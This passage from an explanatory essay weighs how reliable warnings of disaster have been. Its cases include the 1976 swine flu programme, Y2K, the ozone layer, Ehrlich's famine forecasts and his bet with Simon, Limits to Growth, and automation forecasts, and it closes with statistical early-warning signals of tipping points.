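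Hansen and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. In the later chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they remain confident that most of the alleged false alarms were not false, and they set out their categories so that others can repeat the exercise. This is a fair answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it does not address the uneven burden of proof, which keeps the number of false alarms low because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Experts can also disagree about the same case. Anderson calls the cranberry scare a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner list it as uncertain.

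The warnings in the four accepted cases were not obviously foolish either. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, and most scientists concluded only later that the mechanism doesn't apply to humans. American officials had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 in case corn blight returned. It did return, but it did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. Studies had found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and regulators did not widely accept food irradiation until the 1980s.

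The 1976 swine flu vaccination programme was the most expensive mistake for which Hansen and Tickner give figures. In January of that year a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, one of whom died. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people, and no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford obtained $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials had vaccinated about 40 million people when they suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. They had reports of 107 cases, six fatal.

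Including state spending, compensation and legal costs, the 1976 vaccination program cost roughly $225 million. The flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented all of a loss that size, its cost-loss threshold, the probability of a pandemic above which it was worth the money, was between 3% and 6%. If it could have prevented half, the threshold was between 6% and 12%. Given what scientists believed in March 1976, a higher probability was reasonable, so vaccinating people could have been a sensible decision even though the alarm proved false. It was harder to justify rejecting one adviser's cheaper suggestion, which was to make the vaccine and store it until the virus reappeared. The head of the Center for Disease Control feared that distributing it would then take too long.

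### Collections of ignored warnings

*Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a report by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, contains 14 histories of hazards, mostly cases in which authorities failed to act on a warning in time. Each history identifies the first credible warning and describes what the authorities then did. The agency's summary is that effective action often came decades after the warning, and in some cases more than a century after. Doctors reported injuries from radiation in 1896. A clear warning about asbestos followed in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last common form until 1999.

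The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) has 20 new case studies, by the count in UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, including lead in petrol and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. *Late lessons* explains in its introduction that the editors chose the topics with help from scientific advisers, and acknowledges that in most of the cases warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Many of the authors had worked on the hazards they described.

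Such histories are good evidence of how authorities fail, but they can't show how often warnings are true, because the editors looked for true ones. The long delays also partly reflect selection, since the editors would have been unlikely to include a danger that regulators dealt with in six months. Maynard, in a review of *Late lessons from early warnings*, complained that readers have no way of knowing how often regulators get things right.

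The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Maynard was not surprised. If a company abandons a drug after a worrying laboratory test, nobody learns whether it would have harmed patients, so the losses from that kind of false alarm stay hidden. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with misses. But they compare four cases that passed a strict test with misses that an editorial team deliberately gathered, so their comparison can't establish the ratio of false alarms to misses.

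Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on the staff of the US National Security Council, tried to turn histories like these into a method. Their 2017 book *Warnings* describes experts who predicted disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident and were ignored. From these cases they derived a checklist called the "Cassandra Coefficient", after the princess of Greek myth who foresaw the fall of Troy but was not believed. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, counts 24 factors in it and notes that Clarke and Eddy leave an analyst to judge how much weight each deserves. The factors cover the warning, the officials who must decide, the warner and the critics. They include whether the event has happened before, whether officials are too busy or lack the expertise to follow the argument, and whether the warner has an off-putting personality.

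Clarke and Eddy hardly tested the list on warnings that failed. According to Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018), by a blogger who invests for a living, they give a little attention to failures such as the population bomb, but it is unclear how their advice would help anyone avoid similar mistakes. This is a serious weakness because cranks also predict unprecedented events and annoy officials. Even if 90% of the ignored experts who were right had warned of something unprecedented, that would help to identify true warnings only if the percentage were lower for false ones. The reviewer makes the same point about the analyst who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008, noting that thousands of similarly competent people are always warning about some company.

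Bayesian Investor also applied the checklist to the warning about the fraudster Bernard Madoff, one of the book's own cases. The warner scored high, the officials moderate, and the warning itself and its critics low, so a true warning received a somewhat low priority. Attempts to apply the checklist to other cases, including al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, ended in "maybe". The book also lists seven future dangers, and one of them, a pandemic, occurred within three years. Many other people had also predicted a pandemic, so this is weak evidence for the checklist.

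One case in the book is a better test than the checklist. Japanese engineers knew of a huge tsunami in 869, and one of them persuaded the company building the Onagawa nuclear plant to put it on higher ground. In 2011 the tsunami stopped just short of the top of the site, while at Fukushima Daiichi, on lower ground, it flooded the reactors' emergency power supplies. Because the same tsunami hit both plants, we can see what the precaution prevented, which is rarely so clear when a disaster is averted.

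### The year 2000 problem

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits. Many programs would therefore treat 2000 as 1900, and might reject a valid bank card or calculate that someone born in 1950 was minus 50 years old. The consultant Peter de Jager publicised the danger in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000". Later predictions ranged from wrong bills to the failure of power grids, banks and air traffic control. Edward Yardeni, a Wall Street economist, put the chance of a global recession at 70%.

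Companies and governments rewrote old programs, replaced machines and tested systems by setting their clocks forward. The research firm Gartner estimated that the work would cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, or roughly 1% of one year's national output.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A ground station that processed data from American spy satellites did break down, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. But the power stayed on, and there was no recession that year.

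Sceptics of the Y2K repairs point out that Italy and Russia started late and spent far less than the United States, yet neither suffered serious disruption. The United States had been worried enough about Russia to let non-essential embassy staff leave Moscow. The economist John Quiggin later made a similar argument about small businesses and schools, many of which had barely prepared and had few problems. He thought it would have been better to repair many systems only if they failed.

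The comparison is informative, but spending was not the only difference. Russian organisations depended less on old, interconnected computer systems than American banks did. Countries that started late could copy solutions from those that had started early, and they bought software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, so American spending protected Italy too. Small firms mostly used standard programs, which a supplier could fix once for everybody, whereas a large bank might have millions of lines of its own code.

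The fault was real, since programs failed in tests when engineers moved the clocks forward, and repairing payroll and banking systems prevented a lot of trouble. The prediction of general collapse looks like a false alarm, because if it had been right, the countries that did the least to prepare should have seen at least some of the collapse. The repairs don't excuse Yardeni's error, because he made his forecast while they were under way and expected them to fall short. The spending is the hardest part to judge, because there were many options between spending nothing and spending $100 billion. The first few billion, spent on the most important systems, probably prevented far more harm than the last few.

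### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that this stability was dangerous, because CFCs would last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Each chlorine atom survives the reaction, so it can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

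Molina and Rowland expected that emissions at the rate of the time would eventually remove between 7% and 13% of the world's ozone. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at over 16% in 1979 but at only 2% to 4% in 1984, so people could reasonably have thought that the danger was shrinking. In 1985, British scientists reported that spring ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by around 40% since the 1970s. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but their warning was far too mild for Antarctica. No model had predicted such a large loss there, because the models left out chemical reactions that take place on the surfaces of polar clouds.

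The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve CFC production. They later tightened the treaty to end production almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 elsewhere. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the treaty would cost $235 billion by 2060, about half the value of the expected benefits to fisheries, farming and materials. The benefit estimate did not include the value of preventing skin cancer and cataracts.

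CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere wherever people release them, so no country can serve as a comparison, and scientists have simulated a world without the treaty. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues ran a model in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065 in the simulation, two-thirds of the world's ozone had gone, and summer ultraviolet radiation at middle latitudes was more than twice as strong. In 2015 Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues calculated that, without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013.

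The result for 2065 depends heavily on the growth assumption, since companies might have abandoned some CFCs anyway. The result for 2013 requires much less guesswork. Slower growth would also mostly have delayed the damage rather than prevented it, because the main CFCs last for 50 to 100 years and would have continued to build up. Measurements support the chemistry too, since the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere peaked in the 1990s and has fallen since, as expected if the treaty was working.

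The response to the ozone warning still partly failed. Thirteen years passed between the first warning and the treaty, and the hole over Antarctica still opens every spring. In 2001, the European Environment Agency expected thousands of extra skin cancers over the next half-century, as the children of that time grew up under a thinner ozone layer. Scientists expect the Antarctic layer to recover around the 2060s.

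### Why success can look like a false alarm

The list of 88 alleged false alarms includes destruction of the ozone layer. Hansen and Tickner found this example in a 1994 book by Joseph Bast and colleagues, and classed it as a real risk. It is easy to mistake a real risk for a false alarm, because people can see what a precaution costs but never see the harm it prevents.

When people have acted on a warning, a quiet outcome may be only weak evidence that the hazard was harmless. Suppose a computer fault is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and repairs would prevent trouble from a dangerous fault nine times in ten. If a country makes the repairs and nothing happens, the chance that the fault was harmless rises only from 50% to 53%. If a second country makes no repairs, a dangerous fault would cause trouble there 90% of the time, and nothing happens, the chance rises to 91%. If a third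 country also makes no repairs, but has so few vulnerable computers that a dangerous fault would cause trouble only 40% of the time, the chance rises to about 63%. The dispute over Italy and Russia is largely about whether they resemble the second country or the third.

The same difficulty gives forecasters an excuse when a disaster they predicted doesn't happen, since almost any of them can say that people listened and prevented it. The excuse is credible only if people did something that could have prevented the harm, and did it in time. The ozone warning clearly meets this condition, because production of CFCs almost completely stopped. A forecaster could also guard against the problem by giving two probabilities in advance, one for the outcome if people take precautions and one for the outcome if they don't, so that it is clear afterwards which one to score.

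## Why some warnings come too early

Many of the hazards in those collections were already hurting people when somebody noticed them, so people disputed whether the harm was real. A warning about a transition usually has to be right about the date as well. People who get the date wrong have often seen a real pressure, but they may underestimate how much others will adapt, guess at a limit nobody has measured, expect a machine to transform an industry as soon as it works, or mistake part of a job for all of it.

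### Famine and the Green Revolution

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich declared that the battle to feed humanity was over. He predicted great famines in the 1970s, and in the revised edition of 1971 he extended the period to include the 1980s. He expected at least ten million people, most of them children, to starve in each year of the 1970s, and wrote that nothing could now prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate.

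The argument was largely arithmetic. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, which doubles it in 35 years, and many poor countries were growing faster. Those countries would need twice as much food within a generation just to keep hunger from getting worse. Ehrlich thought their harvests were falling further behind their needs each year, and he saw no sign of the drop in birth rates that had followed industrialisation elsewhere.

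Famine deaths fell instead. The World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality* estimates that famines killing more than 100,000 people caused about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970, but fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022. Ehrlich's minimum forecast for a single year was higher than the total for that half-century. The count excludes people who died of malnutrition outside large famines, but the world's overall death rate also fell.

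Asian farmers had adopted high-yielding wheat and rice, along with fertiliser and irrigation, in what became known as the Green Revolution. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Birth rates then fell across most of the world. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) reports that Norman Borlaug, who bred the new wheat, called the crops a temporary reprieve in his 1970 Nobel lecture, and that Ehrlich said in 2009 that his book had been "way too optimistic".

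When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times called his predictions "premature". Genetic Literacy Project's *The battle to feed humanity is over* (2026) objected that they were wrong. On famine, "wrong" is more accurate, because famine on the scale Ehrlich described has not come. He also could not claim credit for averting the famines, because he had said that crash programmes could not prevent them.

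### A bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought people would usually adapt in this way. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which leads people to use less, recycle more, look for new deposits and invent substitutes. In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials he expected to become more expensive. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The loser would pay the change in the metals' total price, adjusted for inflation. By 1990 all five adjusted prices had fallen, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

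Economists have since rerun the bet over other periods. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) adjusted prices for inflation, as the original bet did. *Luck or insight?* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) instead calculated how long a blue-collar worker would have to work to buy the metals.

| Method | Ten-year periods | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices adjusted for inflation (Kiel and colleagues) | 99 | 61.6% | 38.4% |
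| Prices in hours of work (Pooley and Tupy) | 110 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| Prices in hours of work, without war years (Pooley and Tupy) | 73 | 30.1% | 69.9% |

Kiel and colleagues concluded that Simon had been lucky, since 1980 to 1990 was one of the 15 worst ten-year periods for Ehrlich's side. But periods that start a year apart share nine years of prices, so their data cover only about eleven separate decades. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the periods, which is equivalent to winning about seven of those eleven decades. A fair coin tossed eleven times has more than a one-in-four chance of landing heads at least seven times.

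The two methods also measure different things. Between 1900 and 2019, the price of the metals rose about 30-fold before adjusting for inflation, while hourly pay rose about 236-fold, so an hour's work bought nearly eight times as much metal in 2019 as in 1900. Metals became easier to afford, but they did not necessarily become more plentiful, because wages can rise faster than the price of something that is getting scarcer.

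A ten-year bet was a poor test of Simon's or Ehrlich's view, as Hannah Ritchie argues in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Both men made claims about the long run, and a war or a recession can make metal prices swing for a decade. Ritchie sides with Simon because the prices of the five metals are now close to their 1900 levels after inflation, although the world produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as it did then.

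The choice of measure mattered as much as the choice of decade. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on environmental conditions and human health, but he refused it. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak found in *Care to Wager Again?* that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead over the first decade on the indicators that could be measured. But the measures of human welfare that Simon preferred mostly improved.

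### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, a think tank. Their computer model, World3, linked population, industry, food, natural resources and pollution. In its "business as usual" scenario, growing industry uses up the best ores and fuels. Extracting what remains takes more and more machinery, which leaves less investment for farms, schools and new factories, and eventually output and population fall. *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (Club of Rome, 2021) says that in this scenario living standards stop rising around 2020 and the collapse starts around 2030.

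Critics often say, wrongly, that *The Limits to Growth* predicted the exhaustion of resources by 1990. In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) traces this claim to a 1972 review and points out that every downturn in the book's scenarios comes after 2000. The book also included a simpler calculation that is easy to mistake for a forecast. If known reserves would last S years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate r, they will last ln(1 + rS)/r years. Copper reserves were enough for 36 years at the 1972 rate, but only 21 years if use kept growing by 4.6% a year. With the same growth in use, five times as much copper would last 48 years.

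The researchers thought this showed that even a huge discovery delays a shortage only briefly while use grows exponentially. But the delay would have been 27 years, from 1993 to 2020, and nobody knew how much copper companies would eventually find. Reserves include only deposits that companies have identified and can mine at a profit, so they can grow as prices rise and technology improves. Despite half a century of mining, the world's copper reserves are now about three times as large as the book's figure.

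The full model has the same problem with dates. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1973 that it had no price mechanism to encourage substitution. Other critics found that small changes to some of its numbers altered the results considerably. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that the researchers built the model to explore ideas but presented it as a tool for prediction, and that critics attacked it as one.

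Defenders reply that most runs end in collapse even when the assumptions change, and *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) also reports this. If the modellers double the initial resources, for example, pollution causes the collapse instead. This makes the general pattern of collapse more robust than any particular date. However, all these runs share a structure in which growth meets limits and society reacts late. If that structure is wrong, changing the numbers may not reveal it.

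Comparisons with real data have not settled the matter. Graham Turner found in 2008, 2012 and 2014 that the world was following business as usual more closely than the two alternatives he tested. Herrington compared four scenarios from a later version of the model with data on ten variables, such as population and food per person. The scenario with exceptional technological progress fit best or tied for best on seven variables, compared with six for the scenario with doubled resources, four for business as usual, and three for a scenario in which society deliberately stops pursuing growth.

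These results are less informative than they sound, because the scenarios barely diverge before 2020. Two scenarios could match the past equally well even though one ends in collapse and the other in a gentle decline. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model's numbers to fit recent data and reduced its overall error by 18%, although the fit for food, resources and human welfare got worse. In the adjusted version, the collapse comes between 2024 and 2030, but the peak in pollution moved by about 50 years, and the paper warns that the timing of this peak is unreliable.

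It is too soon to call *The Limits to Growth* a false alarm or a premature warning. The next decade will test it much better than the past five decades did, because that is when its scenarios diverge.

### Waiting for factories to change

Some warnings come too early because the warner expects a new technology to have its full effect as soon as it works. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how long American factories took to benefit from electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. It took until around 1920 for their share to reach about half.

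In a typical factory of the 1880s, one large steam engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, so they saved some fuel but worked much as before. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and move into lighter, single-storey buildings.

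Owners had little reason to demolish a factory that still made money, so many waited until their buildings and equipment wore out. They also needed cheaper electricity and engineers who knew how to design the new plants. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration, in a statistical sense, to the spread of these smaller motors. Someone who predicted in 1882 that electricity would soon transform factories would have been about 40 years early.

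David told this story to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. American productivity growth did speed up after 1995, as his comparison suggested it might, but slowed again about a decade later. We can't predict from one historical case how long the next technology will take, but we can learn what to look for, such as whether users can adopt a technology within their existing buildings and routines or have to replace them.

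### Tasks mistaken for jobs

People who warn about automation often see that a machine can do part of someone's work and conclude that the person will soon have no work at all. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes made the phrase "technological unemployment" famous in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, but he considered the problem temporary. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that people might work only 15 hours a week.

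Output per person in Britain and the United States has since risen within the range Keynes predicted, but full-time employees still work around 40 hours a week. People used much of the gain to consume more. Unemployment rose sharply soon after Keynes wrote, reaching about 25% in the United States in 1933. The main cause was a collapse in spending, though many people blamed machines. By 1944 unemployment was close to 1%, even though factories had more machinery than ever.

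In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with few workers, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income. American unemployment, then about 5%, fell to 3.5% by 1969, and employment grew by more than 8 million. A national commission reported in 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and blamed the earlier unemployment mainly on weak demand.

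Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford were more careful in *The Future of Employment* (2013). With the help of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether 70 occupations could be fully automated. They then used an algorithm to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations, based on descriptions of the skills each one requires. The occupations with a probability above 70% accounted for 47% of American workers, and they thought these jobs could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two".

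In 2013 "The Future of Employment", by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. The paper estimated what machines could do and explicitly did not predict how many jobs would disappear, but many people repeated the 47% as a forecast of job losses. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used surveys of what individual workers did, and put the share of jobs at high risk at 9% across 21 developed countries. Many people in occupations rated as high-risk also spent time on tasks that machines did badly, such as dealing with customers.

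American employment grew by about 17 million between 2013 and 2023. This counts against predictions of mass unemployment within a decade, but it can't refute Frey and Osborne's estimate of how many jobs could be automated, because employers may keep people in a job long after a machine could do it, and displaced workers may find other jobs. The two decades they allowed also run until 2033.

A warning about jobs can be wrong for a long time and then partly come true, as happened with bank tellers. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines helped American banks cut the number of tellers in a typical urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in cities, and the total number of tellers did not fall. It has fallen sharply since about 2010, as customers have moved to online and mobile banking.

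### Climate models that got the timing right

Long-range warnings do not always come too early. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with the temperatures measured after each was published. The scientists who made the projections therefore could not have adjusted their models to fit those measurements. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming.

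A climate projection combines a forecast of how much greenhouse gas people will emit with a forecast of how much the planet will warm as a result. Hausfather and colleagues separated the two by comparing the warming with the change in forcing, the extra energy that the gases and other influences trap. On this test, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

The best-known example is a projection that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988. His middle scenario overestimated the later warming by about half, mostly because it assumed too much methane and too many CFCs. Amounts were lower than he expected partly because the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs, which trap heat as well as destroying ozone. Given the right amounts, the model would have predicted about the right warming, although someone who looked only at temperature might conclude that it was far too sensitive to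 greenhouse gases.

Separating the two forecasts also helps identify models that were right by luck. If a model used too high a figure for emissions and too low a figure for the warming they cause, the errors could cancel and produce the right temperature. The model would still mislead anyone who used it to decide how far to cut emissions.

Ehrlich's warning failed because its assumptions about harvests and births were wrong. A population that grows by 2% a year does double in 35 years, and people would have starved if harvests had stayed the same. Global temperature is easier to predict than famine, though, because conservation of energy constrains it, while farmers can switch to different wheat. Accurate forecasts of average temperature also don't show that scientists can predict how much damage warming will do.

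### How accurate forecasts are over decades

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, including pocket telephones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had experts judge how the forecasts turned out. They rated fewer than half as both correct and on time.

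About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications succeeded, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributed this to computing's long, steady trend of rising performance and falling cost, which let forecasters estimate roughly when a product would become affordable. This explanation is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and one list by two authors is a small sample. The success rate across all fields is clearer evidence of overconfidence, since Kahn and Wiener had called all 100 innovations very likely.

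Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy looked for better evidence in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review of studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He concluded that the studies reveal surprisingly little about how accurate such forecasts are. Most of the original forecasters had used vague wording and given no probabilities, so later researchers had to guess what would count as success. It was also hard to tell how difficult the questions had been, and a forecaster can reach 90% accuracy by making easy predictions, such as that a country will keep its borders.

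*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and three colleagues, 2023) examines experts' estimates, made in 1988 and 1997, of the chances that countries would acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists on nuclear proliferation were more accurate than people who knew less about the subject, but specialists on borders were not. Accuracy also fell faster over time on questions where expertise had given no advantage at the start.

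The researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a reasonable chance. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders, so the results rest on a small number of events, and skill at forecasting them may not carry over to faster changes. Still, the results suggest that if specialists in a field can't forecast better than outsiders over five years, there is little reason to trust the dates they give for events 25 years away.

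Warnings seem to give more accurate dates when physics limits what can happen, when there is a steady trend, or when forecasting skill has been proven over shorter periods, but researchers haven't tested any of these factors across a large, representative set of warnings. A steady trend is the easiest of the three to misuse. World population had grown faster and faster for most of two centuries when Ehrlich extrapolated it, and the growth rate peaked at about the time his book came out.

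## Statistical signs that a system is near a sudden change

Ehrlich and the *Limits to Growth* team tried to calculate when the world would reach a limit. Other scientists look for signs that a system is becoming less stable, which they can do without knowing where its limit is. They study small fluctuations in systems such as lakes and fish populations. These fluctuations may change recognisably before the system reaches a tipping point, where a slight further push sets off a large, self-reinforcing change. Several teams have tried the method on human societies.

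### Critical slowing down

Near some tipping points, the forces that hold a system in place weaken, so the system takes longer to recover from small shocks, much as a nudged ball takes longer to settle in a shallow bowl than in a steep one. Scientists call this critical slowing down. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that it makes fluctuations larger and more persistent, because the effects of one shock have not faded when the next arrives.

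A simple model shows how this works:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its normal state, and a is the fraction of that distance left after one time step. This fraction is also the autocorrelation, the correlation between one observation and the next. If the noise at each step is independent of what came before, the variance V of x satisfies V = a²V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise. Rearranging gives V = σ²/(1 − a²).

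| Value of a | Share of a shock left after five steps | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 50.3 |

Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore makes the variance about four times as large, even though the shocks are the same size. As a approaches 1, the system stops recovering and the variance grows without limit.

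Some evidence of this comes from outside models. In an analysis described by Scheffer and colleagues, autocorrelation rose before all eight of the ancient abrupt climate changes studied, including the one that covered Antarctica in ice about 34 million years ago. The variance of the brain's electrical activity can also rise minutes before an epileptic seizure.

Detecting such a rise takes a lot of data. If the true value of *a* is 0.5, an estimate from 50 yearly observations has a margin of error of about 0.24. A researcher could detect an increase from 0.5 to 0.9 in records of that length, but not one from 0.5 to 0.6.

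### Where the signals fail

Variance can rise just because the shocks get bigger. If a stays at 0.5 and the typical shock doubles in size, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.33 times the original noise variance, nearly the same as if a had risen to 0.9. Researchers therefore check autocorrelation as well. But *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) warns that both measures can rise in a system with no tipping point if the shocks become more persistent, for example if dry years start to come in runs.

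Some sudden changes come without warning. A big enough shock can knock a stable system out of its current state, and a sudden, permanent change in conditions leaves no time for the system's recovery from small disturbances to slow gradually. Conditions can also change too fast for a system to keep up, even if a slower change of the same size would have been harmless. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reports that signals may appear before this last kind of change, but that researchers designed most of them for a slow approach to a threshold.

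Variance and autocorrelation can also fall before a sudden change. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Watson, 2019) describes systems in which this happens because the bowl becomes narrower and steeper. Slowing down can also precede smooth, reversible changes. If researchers accept either a rise or a fall as a warning, they will find more warnings by chance, so they need to know beforehand which one to expect.

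### Studying only the systems that collapsed

Many tests of these signals use records of systems that had already collapsed. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) showed that this can make the signals look more successful than they are. They simulated populations that tend to die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. Before those collapses, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to rise than in the populations as a whole.

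A stable population normally recovers from losses, so it can collapse by chance only through a rapid run of them, and such a run raises both measures. Boettiger and Hastings's follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), points out that other populations suffer a similar run of losses and recover. This is why the warnings count as false even when the population collapses. A study of collapses alone leaves out the populations that recovered, just as a collection of ignored warnings about hazards leaves out the false ones.

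The prosecutor's fallacy gets its name from criminal trials. A prosecutor may show that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match the evidence, and conclude that the defendant is almost certainly guilty. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. Similarly, a chance collapse may be very unlikely in any one system, but researchers who search the historical record for collapses will find some that happened by chance.

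Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a specific model of an approaching tipping point, which gave no false warnings in the 266 cases. They recommend repeated experiments, because an experimenter can keep the results from every system, whether or not it collapses.

Selective reporting makes the published record hard to interpret. Dakos and colleagues found 229 studies that applied early warning signals to real data. About 68% reported success, only 3.4% reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. None of the social science studies, about 12% of the total, reported failure. Dakos and colleagues advise caution because most of the studies looked back at changes that had already happened and because journals prefer positive results. Societies are harder to measure than lakes, so the lack of reported failures in the social science studies probably reflects selective reporting.

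A better test would include many similar cases, some of which did not change. Reddit's 2022 r/place event provided such cases. Over 10 million people coloured pixels on a shared online canvas, and groups defended about 10,900 pictures against rivals. Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025), in *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, trained a model to predict when a picture would suddenly change. It detected half of the changes that happened within the next 20 minutes, with a false positive rate of 3.6%, and clearly outperformed standard signals such as variance. The model also worked on the 2023 event. Some pictures recovered from attacks more slowly before they changed, while others showed signs of speeding up.

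Even this model could produce mostly false alarms if changes were rare. If one check in 100 fell within 20 minutes of a change, only about 12% of its alarms would be correct. Nobody has thousands of comparable societies to train such a model on.

### Signals before prehistoric collapses

Archaeologists can date some timbers to the year the tree was cut down. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2021) used such dates to measure yearly building activity in the south-western United States between about 500 and 1300. It examined five sharp falls in construction, most of which coincided with lasting changes in settlements, pottery and architecture. Autocorrelation and variance rose before four of the five. A comparison with 1,000 randomised versions of the record gave an estimated probability of 0.0038 that such rises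 in autocorrelation would occur by chance.

Bad weather alone doesn't explain the pattern, because maize harvests had suffered equally severe setbacks at other times without a collapse. The exception to the pattern was the most dramatic of the five collapses, in the late 1200s, when the remaining farmers left the Four Corners area altogether. The signals before it were erratic, so the method gave no clear warning. The climate deteriorated sharply at the same time, so an outside shock may have caused the collapse, but the record for that period is also short.

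The four apparent successes could also be a result of growth in construction, since the team looked for signals while construction was growing. When people felled few trees, random gaps in the surviving wood would cause much of the variation from year to year and hide any persistence. As the numbers grew, the gaps would matter less, so autocorrelation could rise without any loss of stability. Variance could rise too, because larger counts tend to vary more. It would help to compare these periods with periods of growth that did not end in collapse, but all five ended in collapse.

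Downey and Haas (2017), in *Early warning signals of demographic collapse detected in a meta-database*, looked for the same signs in Stone Age Europe, where populations grew after farming arrived and later collapsed. They used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains as a rough measure of population and found that autocorrelation and variance rose before the collapse in seven of nine regions. Radiocarbon dates are often uncertain by decades, so this record is much less precise than the tree rings. The researchers also knew in advance that these populations had collapsed.

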